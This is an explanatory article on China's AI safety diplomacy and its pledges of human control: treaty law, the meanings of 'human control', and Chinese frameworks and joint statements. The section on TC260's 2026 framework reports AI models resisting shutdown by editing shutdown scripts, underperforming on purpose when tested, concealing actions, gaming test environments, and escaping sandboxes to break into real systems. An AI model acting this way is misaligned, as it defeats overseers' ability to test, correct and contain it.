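# AI safety diplomacy between China and other Asian states since 2023, and its pledges of human control

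## What makes a diplomatic pledge binding, and what does "human control" mean?

AI safety diplomacy is negotiation between governments about the dangers of artificial intelligence. These include accidents, criminal misuse and loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Since 2023, China has taken part at global summits, at the United Nations and in talks with other Asian governments, including Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and the other members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Most of the results are joint statements and summit declarations. The main exception is an agreement that governments signed in Shanghai in July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

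Many of these documents contain a pledge, or something close to a pledge, that AI will stay under human control, meaning that people will be able to direct, limit and stop it. How much this obliges a government to do depends on the document's legal standing, the wording of the sentence, and what people are supposed to be controlling. Diplomats use "human control" when discussing AI in general, weapons that pick their own targets, and the launch of nuclear missiles.

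### What turns a text into a treaty

States that want to bind themselves in law use treaties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, contains the rules for them. Its second article defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a glossary for the agreements that the UN registers, adds that the parties must have intended to create legal rights and duties, and most disputes are about this requirement. China's 1984 Joint Declaration with the United Kingdom on Hong Kong, for example, is a treaty, although governments often call an agreement a declaration because they do not want to be legally bound, as with the Rio Declaration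 of 1992.

Outsiders usually have to infer what negotiators intended from what they wrote. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for developing international law, is trying to set out how to do this, and in June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee, Rolf Einar Fife, presented five draft conclusions. According to his *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (Fife, 2026), a clause to the effect that a text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants meant, though the rest of the text may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh the available signs together, case by case, including the circumstances in which governments adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. Some committee members wanted the clause to create a presumption. Others refused, and also did not want anyone to infer a binding agreement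 from the clause's absence. The draft conclusions are provisional, and the Commission has postponed its list of signs until 2027.

The US State Department's Office of Treaty Affairs, in its *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*, advises negotiators who do not want to bind themselves to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" and to write "should", "intend to" or "expect to". It also advises them to call themselves participants rather than parties, to leave out the phrase "entry into force", and to avoid "will", which Americans may read as binding and others may not. The office warns that other countries' practice may differ, so this guidance should be applied with some caution to a Chinese or Indonesian text. Still, the verbs common in AI diplomacy, such as "support", "call for" and "encourage", are weak by any country's standard, because they express an attitude without committing anyone to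 act.

### Six kinds of document

Governments use six forms again and again in this field. From the least to the greatest legal force, as states normally use them, they are:

1. A chair's statement, which is the host's own summary of a meeting. The other participants have not necessarily agreed it word by word, so it is uncertain evidence even of their opinions.
2. A joint statement, which two or more governments do agree, usually after a visit or a summit. It is normally non-binding: it states political intent and creates no duty under international law.
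3. A leaders' declaration, a joint text with heads of state or government behind it. A government that abandons one embarrasses its own leader, which is a political cost and not a legal one.
4. A memorandum of understanding, which usually sets out technical or working arrangements and needs no ratification. Many memoranda are non-binding, but the United States has concluded some that it regards as binding. Fife cited a case between Somalia and Kenya at the International Court of Justice as one in which the label was not enough to go by.
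5. A resolution of the UN General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote.
6. A treaty in force.

The General Assembly resolution ranks above a firmly worded memorandum here because of its breadth and because its content can become binding over time. On the day of its adoption, it may well oblige states to less than the memorandum does. Mathias Forteau, who leads the International Law Commission's work on non-binding agreements, treats a resolution of an international organization as the organization's own act, not an agreement among the states that voted for it. His second report (United Nations, 2025) also quotes an Australian court that counted General Assembly resolutions among "non-binding documents". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was not binding at first, but some of its provisions later became binding as customary law, the unwritten rules that states come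 to accept as obligatory.

A government breaks no law by ignoring a non-binding text, but such texts do have some legal uses. If the parties to a treaty later issue a joint statement about what one of its terms means, judges may consider it when interpreting the treaty, even though the statement creates no duty by itself. The State Department's lawyers say non-binding documents can also carry "significant moral or political weight".

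### Signature, ratification, entry into force

A treaty binds a state only after that state gives what lawyers call its consent to be bound. For routine treaties between two countries, signing is often enough. For more important treaties, the signature is provisional, and the state consents later by ratifying. To ratify, its government obtains whatever approval domestic law requires, then delivers a formal document to the treaty's custodian. States that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

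Even after states ratify a treaty, it must enter into force before its terms bind them. A treaty with many members commonly enters into force once a set number of states have consented to be bound. If the treaty sets no condition, the Vienna Convention requires the consent of every negotiating state. If thirty governments sign a treaty that needs ten ratifications and only nine ratify, its terms bind none of them. When the tenth ratifies, the treaty binds those ten but not the other twenty. Meanwhile, signatories have a light duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless they make clear that they will not join.

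Once a treaty is in force, its parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. It creates no obligations for states that have not consented, so an AI treaty that leaves out a country with leading AI companies would not bind that country. Even a binding treaty can be hard to enforce, because there is no world police force and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its authority. Injured parties ordinarily have to protest, claim redress or, in serious cases, suspend the treaty themselves. Enforcement is stronger only if the treaty provides for it, for example through inspectors, a compulsory court or the loss of membership rights.

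### Four questions for any pledge

A document's rank shows whether its words could create a duty. Four questions help determine whether a particular sentence does: who must do what, by when, who checks compliance, and what happens after a breach.

An invented example of the language common in joint statements is "The two sides call for AI to remain under human control at all times." This sentence commits the two governments only to calling for control and doesn't specify who must act. "Remain under human control" might mean an off switch, a person's approval of every decision, or a licensing law. "At all times" is a duration and sets no date by which anything has to change. The sentence provides for no inspector, and it is hard to see what one would inspect. The pledge also could not be breached. If a company in one of the two countries released a system that nobody could stop, its government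 would still have kept its word, because it had promised only to call for human control.

A second invented sentence is more specific: "From 1 January 2028 no Party shall permit a company on its territory to operate an AI system that the company cannot shut down within ten minutes." It gives each government that joins a duty, defines the forbidden act fairly clearly, and sets a date. An engineer could test a system by timing its shutdown. Parties would still argue about, for instance, what counts as one system or how to treat copies that go on running in another country, but they would be arguing about whether somebody had broken a rule. The sentence leaves the last two questions open because it provides for no inspector and no penalty. Other articles would have to supply these, such as a yearly shutdown test before foreign observers and the suspension of a party that fails it twice.

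Whether a document is legally binding and whether a sentence in it commits governments to anything specific are separate questions. If governments moved the first sentence into a ratified treaty, it would still require nothing of anyone, and Forteau's report recognises "non-binding provisions in treaties" as a category of its own. If they put the second into a joint statement, no court could apply it, but newspapers could still report whether a government had done what it promised. Readers therefore need to know both a text's legal status and what its wording commits governments to do, and they will need to check both in WAICO's founding agreement.

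### Human control over what?

If a treaty used the words "human control" without defining them, judges would have to start with their ordinary meaning, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. That would help them little, because the phrase can refer to control over at least three different things.

In its broadest sense, "human control" applies to AI systems in general, whatever people use them for. The phrase mostly has this sense in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by an American research institute that wants governments to restrain the development of superhuman AI. China's UN ambassador Zhang Jun spoke in 2023 of mankind's ability "to press the stop button at critical moments", and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that he wanted to ensure that AI is "always under human control". Such remarks reflect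 a worry about losing control of AI, but they don't specify who holds the control (the developer, the user, the state) or how anyone would measure it. Speakers also easily mix this sense with others. Zhang mentioned "autonomous machine killing", which belongs to the debate on weapons, in the same sentence as risks beyond human control.

The debate over lethal autonomous weapons is older and more exact. These are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the definition. Diplomats discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. The usual phrase there is "meaningful human control". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), attributes the phrase to the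 British non-profit Article 36.

The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude control that exists only in name. Officials often call a person "in the loop" when a weapon cannot fire without that person's action, and "on the loop" when the person watches and can step in. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) uses a simple example to show why these terms are not enough. An operator who presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on, with no other information, is in the loop but decides nothing. The group therefore wanted delegates to ask what makes control over *individual attacks* meaningful, so that one general approval at the start of a war would not count.

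It is less clear what would count as human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, applies the term to the selection and engagement of targets, which specialists call a weapon's critical functions. This includes when, where and how soldiers use the weapon, against whom or what, and with what effects. Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control* deliberately leaves open how far away, in distance or in time, a person may be from an attack and still control it, and uses the word "meaningful" mainly to mark a concept that governments have yet to define together. One of the concept's originators has since insisted, in remarks for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that control means a set of processes and rules, not a physical hold on the weapon. On that view, a commander who sets the type of target, the area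 and the hours of operation beforehand might be in control of a missile that nobody can recall.

Critics regard this openness as the main defect. Just Security's early article *Defining Meaningful Human Control* found no clear or agreed definition. *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* argues that nobody knows what the concept means in practice, and that an abstraction that ignores how armed forces operate is of little use to them. The criticism has force, since two governments can endorse the phrase and then buy quite different weapons. But the looseness is also part of why so many found the phrase acceptable. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use it too, and argue that such weapons make meaningful control difficult or impossible.

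The narrowest pledge of human control covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MIRI's summary, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not be given control of these weapons. Only a few people in each nuclear-armed state could ever break such a pledge. It does not cover the software that might detect an incoming missile or advise a president on how to respond, so a president could keep the pledge and still order a launch because an AI system had mistaken a flock of birds for an attack.

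A state can consistently accept one of these and resist another, because they restrict it to different degrees. Endorsing human control of AI in general commits a state to almost nothing while nobody has defined a test for it. A rule on weapons would restrict arsenals that armies are building now, especially where commanders most want autonomy, as when an enemy jams the radio link and a drone can no longer wait for approval. Most leaders presumably want to keep the nuclear launch decision anyway, so they would give up little by pledging to do so, although a state that fears a first strike against its leadership might hesitate to rule out automatic retaliation. A government's declaration that it supports human control is therefore hardly informative until one knows which of the three it means.

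### Main events, 2023–2026

The Chinese statements in this table come mostly from MIRI's collection, whose compilers were looking for signs of willingness to cooperate.

| Date | Event | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | First summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague | International summit |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun speaks of a "stop button" for AI at the UN Security Council | Speech |
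| October 2023 | China issues its Global AI Governance Initiative | One government's principles |
| November 2023 | China, the United States and others sign the Bletchley Declaration in Britain | Summit declaration |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons | Understanding between leaders |
| February 2025 | China founds its AI safety institute, CnAISDA | National institution |
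| July 2025 | China publishes a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposes a world AI cooperation body | One government's plan |
| December 2025 | The United States launches Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains | Coalition of states |
| July 2026 | Xi calls in Shanghai for AI "always under human control" | Speech |
| July 2026 | Governments sign WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai | Founding agreement |
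| September 2026 | The Chinese standards body TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Domestic framework |

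## How does China define AI safety and human control?

Chinese officials mostly use "human control" in its broadest sense and seldom define it. Foreign governments have to infer the meaning from context. The phrase usually appears with the words "safe" and "reliable" and a demand that every country be free to develop AI, and quite often with a complaint about American trade policy. Governments can also compare Chinese diplomats' international statements with the documents a standards committee in Beijing writes for Chinese companies, which are far more specific about how people might lose control of AI.

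### The Chinese terms

China usually describes the AI it wants in English as "safe, reliable and controllable", or *anquan*, *kekao* and *kekong* in Chinese. *Anquan* covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from enemies, so English translators have to choose between them. The Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), uses the word for a quality of AI systems, for relations between states and for public order. The English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), translates these as "secure", "security" and "social security" respectively. An official who speaks of AI *anquan* may therefore be referring to the risk of a model that nobody can switch off, foreign hacking or leaked medical records. The passage on AI safety in the Shanghai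 Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) starts with data security and privacy.

*Kekong* means "can be controlled", without specifying by whom. Often it is the people who run the system. In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, describes models that kept working after being ordered to shut down, and warns that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt.

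China also treats control as a matter of state authority. Under the Initiative, anyone who supplies AI abroad should obey the host country's laws, and the Chinese text, unlike the English, adds that they should accept its jurisdiction. In OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentator lists dangers that TC260 includes and American documents omit, such as "cognitive warfare" and unlawful content that threatens the state's ideological security. On this view, a chatbot that its operator could stop at any moment would still be unsafe if it spread political material the authorities ban.

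Chinese businesspeople also use the word "controllability" when they talk about supply. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Zhang Jianzhong, founder of the chip designer Moore Threads, on basing AI development on "independence and controllability". Zhang was talking about computing power, so he presumably meant chips that no foreign government can cut off. In that sense, a Chinese data centre full of American processors would not be controllable, even if its engineers had complete control over it.

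The longer phrase, "always under human control", does identify the controller, but *renlei*, the Chinese word for "human" here, means humankind, not an individual person. A Chinese reader would take the phrase as a demand that humanity stay in charge of AI. It doesn't specify whether an operator has to watch any given system, which makes it very different from the "meaningful human control" of the Geneva debate.

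Officials also pair security with development, and say that governments should give the two equal emphasis. In diplomacy, this lets Beijing object to safety measures that keep technology from poorer countries, or from China. The balance is not quite equal at home, where TC260 repeats the formula in its principles for 2026 but calls innovation the "first priority", while treating risk prevention as the starting point and purpose of its work. It wants regulators to let companies try new products in supervised "sandboxes", with some tolerance for error, and to act promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival. The country's AI safety institute also has both goals in its name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

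### From the 2023 Initiative to Wang Yi's remarks in October 2026

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). Under the Initiative's one sentence on human control, "R&D entities", which would include companies and laboratories, should make AI more explainable and predictable, always keep it under human control, and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. The sentence is weak by the four tests set out earlier, because it assigns these entities a task but sets no date and provides for no inspector or penalty. Governments need only promote a risk-based testing system.

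In the preceding paragraph, on trade, China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry was plainly referring to the United States, which had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but did not name it. The Chinese text is harsher than the English, because in it the ministry accuses those responsible of acting maliciously.

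On 23 October, China's ambassador Zhang Jun sent the Initiative to the UN Secretary-General and asked him to circulate it as a document of the General Assembly. The United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) consists of that letter and an annex. It has a UN document number, but it placed no obligations on other states because the letter asked only for circulation, not a vote. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reported that Gao Lin, who heads a bureau of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, proposed in early November that standards drafters use the Initiative as their guiding framework. He also wanted people to promote it "across various platforms and occasions".

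The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in July 2024 produced the Shanghai Declaration, which Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, explains as an effort to extend and implement the Initiative. Sources differ on who issued it. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) says the city of Shanghai released it, whereas Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024) presents it as China's own position. The declaration uses firm verbs such as "agree", "resolve" and "decide", but it has no list of signatories and ends by only looking forward to "positive responses" from governments and others. It does not use the phrase "human control", referring instead to "controllability" and to using AI to guard against AI risks "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision".

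The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again leaves out human control. Premier Li Qiang announced it at the 2025 conference, where he warned that governments must weigh AI's development against its security risks. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, headlined its story *Human control in AI race*, although the plan doesn't use the phrase. Safety is the tenth of the plan's thirteen points. It calls for risk assessment, testing by category and level of risk, shared information about threats, emergency response, and ways of tracing AI services to prevent misuse. The ministry also left out its 2023 criticism of coercive measures and asked countries only to "reduce and remove technology barriers".

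Both themes reappeared two months later at the UN Security Council. In September 2025, Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told an open debate that it was "essential to ensure that AI remains under human control", and in the same sentence called for preventing lethal autonomous weapons that work without human intervention. The meaning of that call depends heavily on how China defines such weapons. He also urged states to oppose "unilateralism and protectionism". The quotations come from CoinGeek, a trade news site that took them from Turkey's Anadolu Agency, so the official English may differ slightly. Like Zhang Jun in 2023, Ma did not separate the two kinds of control, and it is hard to tell how much each concerned him.

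In July 2026 Xi himself used the phrase at WAIC. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he also said the authorities should watch both the "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks of AI. Both terms are technical categories used by TC260, a standards committee. Intrinsic risks arise from defects in the technology itself, and derivative risks from its wider effects on society.

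The World AI Conference's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) is the host's summary of that meeting. The seventh of its fifteen points covers AI in general and calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to prevent abuse and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The means are clearer than before, but the task now belongs to an unspecified "we" rather than to companies and laboratories, as it did in 2023.

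Point 8 concerns frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Its main concern is cyberattacks on finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and its proposed remedy is for "global leading AI enterprises" to act prudently, add guardrails and deploy their models safely. Those enterprises include American companies that did not help write the text.

The most specific wording is in point 9, on AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Agents "must" have defined decision-making authority, clear limits on their behaviour, and mechanisms for tracing their actions and raising an alarm. An auditor could at least check whether an agent keeps a log and has a list of permitted actions. In point 2, the conference urges countries to build a new economic model "led by AI agents", so it wants to limit agents while also giving them a leading role in the economy.

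The conference drew visitors from more than 100 countries and international organizations, including the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. The text is only a chair's statement, so they did not necessarily endorse it. Governments also signed the WAICO agreement during the conference, which has its own terms.

After American technology executives called for slower AI development in September 2026, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry how China saw the risks. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's answer, reported in Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), included nearly every element of China's official language on AI safety. He said that countries should strengthen safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", that China gives development and security equal emphasis and wants AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable",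 and that "no single country or enterprise" can find the solution alone. He did not say whether AI companies should slow down.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi was more direct on 23 October, when he met two Americans, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports him as saying that China and the United States had both the capability and the responsibility to keep AI's development under human control. He wanted the two countries to discuss rules and standards that would apply globally, a less multilateral proposal than Guo's.

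### Three versions of the safety framework

TC260 published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. The Reuters report in The Straits Times gives the wording on loss of control in the first two versions. The OhmyNews commentator relies on Wen Yuheng, a scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, for the structure of all three versions.

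| Version | On loss of control | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2024) | Drafters cannot rule out that future AI will obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control | Concentrates on risks within the technology and in its use |
| 2.0 (September 2025) | A sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence comes first; a new principle is "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | Adds effects on jobs and ethics |
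| 3.0 (14 September 2026) | Self-improvement is a trend already visible; drafters describe models that resisted shutdown, deceived testers and broke out of test environments | Treats agents and robots separately; adds five grades of risk |

The first version described a possible future. The next version, a year later, added a mechanism, the leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on the regulator's website mentioned risks to human survival and AI "breaking loose". The 2026 preface says that AI now shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to make better systems, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

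Citing industry reports, a box in the 2026 text describes models that changed or disabled the shutdown script when ordered to stop, then continued their tasks. Others recognized that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some exploited flaws in the test environment to raise their scores, escaped, and broke into real systems elsewhere. TC260 doesn't name any companies, but the last example probably refers to the July 2026 intrusion by escaped OpenAI agents into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Chinese developers have had problems too. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 model got around a British government testing sandbox in August.

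TC260 treats these incidents as faults that engineers should correct, and lists them under intrinsic risks with factual errors and poor alignment. It lists escape from human control under derivative risks, along with harm to social structures, culture and the environment. These categories overlap, because a model that gets around its own shutdown script has already escaped someone's control, at least briefly. But the division suggests that the drafters see present incidents as defects, and the loss of human control over AI as a whole as a possible later consequence.

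Principle 1.5 of the 2026 framework matches point 7 of the Chair's Statement almost word for word. Both cover laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency response, and both end with human control. The two texts appeared only two months apart, so officials seem likely to have worked from a shared template.

None of the three versions is a law. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) confirms that TC260, which drafts technical standards, issued each of them. News reports sometimes credit the CAC, which guided the work on the latest version, and this makes the framework sound more like a regulator's order than it is. The drafters hope only to build a "practical consensus". Ignoring the framework does not in itself break any rule, and it gives foreign governments no rights. Its influence is indirect. The OhmyNews commentator says the framework shapes national standards, which shape rules for each industry,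 and companies then grade their own risks accordingly.

In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a scheme that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre concedes in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

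AI agents already face more specific rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines that list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines require developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour and to recover from it. Users should keep the final say over the agent's decisions. According to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese companies must comply with mandatory standards, so adopting this one would make at least one part of human control a legal duty in China. A general AI law is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, said at a UN meeting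 in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

### Is the concern about loss of control sincere?

Remarks by Chinese leaders are some evidence that Beijing is worried about AI. MIRI collects many of them, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would bring a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The collection also cites The Economist on a July 2024 Communist Party meeting, whose official report listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and, for the first time, called for monitoring AI safety. Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist and one of the heads of CnAISDA, has said that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". However, speeches don't commit Beijing to act, and MIRI's selection favors the view that Beijing is worried.

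The domestic texts are better evidence of whether China is serious about human control. TC260 wrote a scenario of AI competing with humans for control into its 2024 framework and sharpened it in 2025, while the diplomats left "human control" out of their conference texts in both years. If the idea were mainly meant to impress foreigners, it would more likely appear in the conference texts than in the domestic ones. The agent guidelines also create work for Chinese companies that Beijing wants to see succeed. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, which brought no obvious diplomatic advantage. However, TC260 prints an English translation in the same volume as the Chinese framework, so its members were certainly thinking of foreign readers too.

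On the other reading, China uses AI safety to pursue two older aims, international standing and relief from American export controls. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from the American standards body ANSI, treats the plan as a sign of China's ambition to shape global governance amid technological competition, and notes that it came out a few days after the White House published its own. When the 2023 Initiative appeared, the state-run Global Times praised China's "cooperative and win-win approach". American politics has made it easier for China to appear responsible. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports Guo's call for safeguards alongside President Trump's dismissal of the warnings a day earlier, a contrast that let Guo sound responsible without offering anything.

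Section 2.1.4(c) of TC260's framework lists among AI's intrinsic safety risks the use by "individual countries" of export controls and other coercive measures to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services. Much of the sentence repeats the 2023 Initiative, but it now mentions export controls by name. By this definition, a US refusal to license a chip shipment makes AI less safe, and a Chinese negotiator can ask for the licence on safety grounds. OhmyNews reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI goes further and includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

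TC260's complaint about foreign supply has some merit as a safety concern. It covers software and services as well as chips, and a hospital does face a safety problem if its foreign supplier suddenly stops security updates. But the complaint is also about "barriers to development", and a country that cannot buy the fastest processors is at a commercial disadvantage, which is different from being in danger. Chinese warnings about powerful models are also not always about loss of control. When State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten critical infrastructure, he was describing American tools that might harm China.

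Both motives can be real at once, and they seem to lie behind different statements. The diplomatic statements on human control fit the strategic reading fairly well, since China gives up nothing by making them and often pairs them with a trade grievance. That reading doesn't explain all the technical warnings, which are too detailed and too inconvenient for Chinese developers. Tse, whose organization works on AI safety in both Beijing and Singapore, thinks that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and rank them differently.

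Better evidence would come from cases where control conflicts with something else Beijing wants. Outside inspection is one such case. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has argued for, although Chinese standards let developers commission third-party assessments and envisage outside researchers auditing open models.

Another is the release of open models, whose internal parameters anyone may download, alter and run. China called for open-source AI in the 2023 Initiative and again, "in a responsible manner", in the Chair's Statement. Kimi K3 is such a model, and Chen and Gu celebrate it as the largest in the world. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip out an open model's safety mechanisms and that developers cannot repair every copy. Nor can developers shut down copies on other people's machines. In favour of open models, TC260 argues that outsiders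 can hardly audit the safety mechanisms of closed ones. Hugging Face also used a Chinese open model to investigate the July break-in after more restricted American ones proved less useful. Beijing encourages open releases, which also help Chinese companies win users abroad, though a government that put preventing loss of control above everything else would probably hesitate over models that nobody can recall.

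## What do China's joint statements with its closer Asian partners say?

China decides what goes into its own initiatives, but a joint statement needs a second government's agreement. Joint statements therefore give some evidence of which parts of China's language on AI other states will accept, and which parts China chooses to ask for. They can cover nearly everything the two countries do together. The statement that China and Malaysia (2025) agreed in Kuala Lumpur has 56 paragraphs, on subjects that include vaccines, mobile networks and pandas, and three of them mention AI.

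None of the AI passages in the five joint statements compared here mentions human control. Xi Jinping agreed one each with Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia when he visited them between 14 and 18 April 2025, and signed another with Vladimir Putin on 8 May 2025. China and Vietnam issued the fifth on 17 April 2026, during a visit by To Lam, who heads Vietnam's Communist Party and is now also its state president. The evidence is strongest for Malaysia, because the phrase appears nowhere in that statement's 56 paragraphs, and weakest for Russia, where it rests on a news summary.

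These five statements are a small sample. China's joint statements with other countries, including Laos, Thailand, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, may be worded differently. All five predate July 2026, when Xi spoke in Shanghai of keeping AI "always under human control", so they cannot show whether the phrase has since appeared in China's bilateral texts.

| Date | Partner | Content on AI | Subject | Global AI Governance Initiative | Follow-up in the text |
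|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Vietnam | AI in two lists of fields for cooperation | Development | Absent from the list of Chinese initiatives | Existing joint committee on science and technology |
| 17 April 2025 | Malaysia | AI as a source of growth; university projects; signed documents | Development | Absent from the list of Chinese initiatives | Joint laboratory for AI and new materials |
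| April 2025 | Cambodia | One point on governance and capacity-building; a signed document | Mainly development | Cambodia "welcomes" it | Invitation to a group of states on capacity-building |
| 8 May 2025 | Russia | UN role, sovereignty, supply chains, capacity-building | Governance and trade | Not in the news summary | Same group of states; a China–BRICS AI centre |
| 17 April 2026 | Vietnam | AI in a list of industries | Development | Not among the initiatives in the Vietnamese news account | Working group on industrial and supply chains |

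### AI as a field of business

Friends of Socialist China's *Detailed joint statements adopted between China and Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia* has English texts of all three April 2025 statements. The website is openly pro-Beijing, but it took the texts from the Vietnamese party newspaper Nhân Dân and China's Foreign Ministry. The Cambodian text is a machine translation from Chinese, so its exact verbs are slightly less reliable.

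China's joint statement with Vietnam lists AI beside clean energy, green development and the digital economy, as an "emerging field" in which the two countries will work together more. It also mentions AI beside semiconductors and nuclear energy, where the governments are only "considering" cooperation. Neither passage mentions any danger from AI.

Joint statements do have room for safety commitments. In the same paragraph as the second mention of AI, China and Vietnam promised to step up cooperation between their nuclear safety regulators and on nuclear standards. Elsewhere they welcomed the UN's convention on cybercrime and urged other countries to sign and ratify it. A year later they made a firmer commitment, to continue their internal procedures towards early ratification, according to VNA's *Vietnam, China issue joint statement on deepening Comprehensive Strategic Cooperative Partnership*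 (2026), an English account from Vietnam's state news agency.

Nuclear safety has decades of international rules behind it and AI has very few. That would explain vaguer wording on AI, but not why the governments left safety out entirely. They could at least have asked the officials responsible for AI to meet, as they did for ministers of defence and public security.

The Malaysian text is more concrete but covers the same subject. In paragraph 17, the two governments say they want to create "new growth points" in advanced manufacturing, AI and quantum technology. In paragraph 34, on education, they support a plan by Peking University and the University of Malaya to set up a joint laboratory for AI and new materials, and work by Zhejiang University with Malaysia's digital economy agency on AI and smart cities. Paragraph 55 records that the two sides signed cooperation documents in several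 areas, including AI. Nothing in paragraph 34 calls for the joint laboratory to study how to make AI systems reliable, though it could.

The word "safe" appears near mentions of AI in these texts, but it describes supply chains. In April 2025, China agreed separately with Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia to build "safe and stable" industrial and supply chains, and the 2026 statement with Vietnam repeats the phrase. The Chinese word is *anquan*, used here to mean security. A "safe" supply chain is one that a hostile government cannot cut, so in practice the phrase repeats the trade complaint in China's 2023 Initiative without accusing anyone.

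### Chinese phrases, and what partners did to them

Some phrases recur so regularly that they must come from Chinese drafts. The clearest case is "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth based on advanced technology. The Malaysian text puts AI directly under this term. The Cambodian text uses a slightly garbled translation of it in the point just before the one on AI.

Vietnam accepted the phrase "new quality productive forces" only for China. The heading of the economic part of its 2025 joint statement with China puts that phrase next to Vietnam's own, "new production forces". The difference has no practical effect on AI, but it shows that Vietnamese negotiators read the Chinese draft closely and altered it when they wanted to, so it is reasonable to look for other changes.

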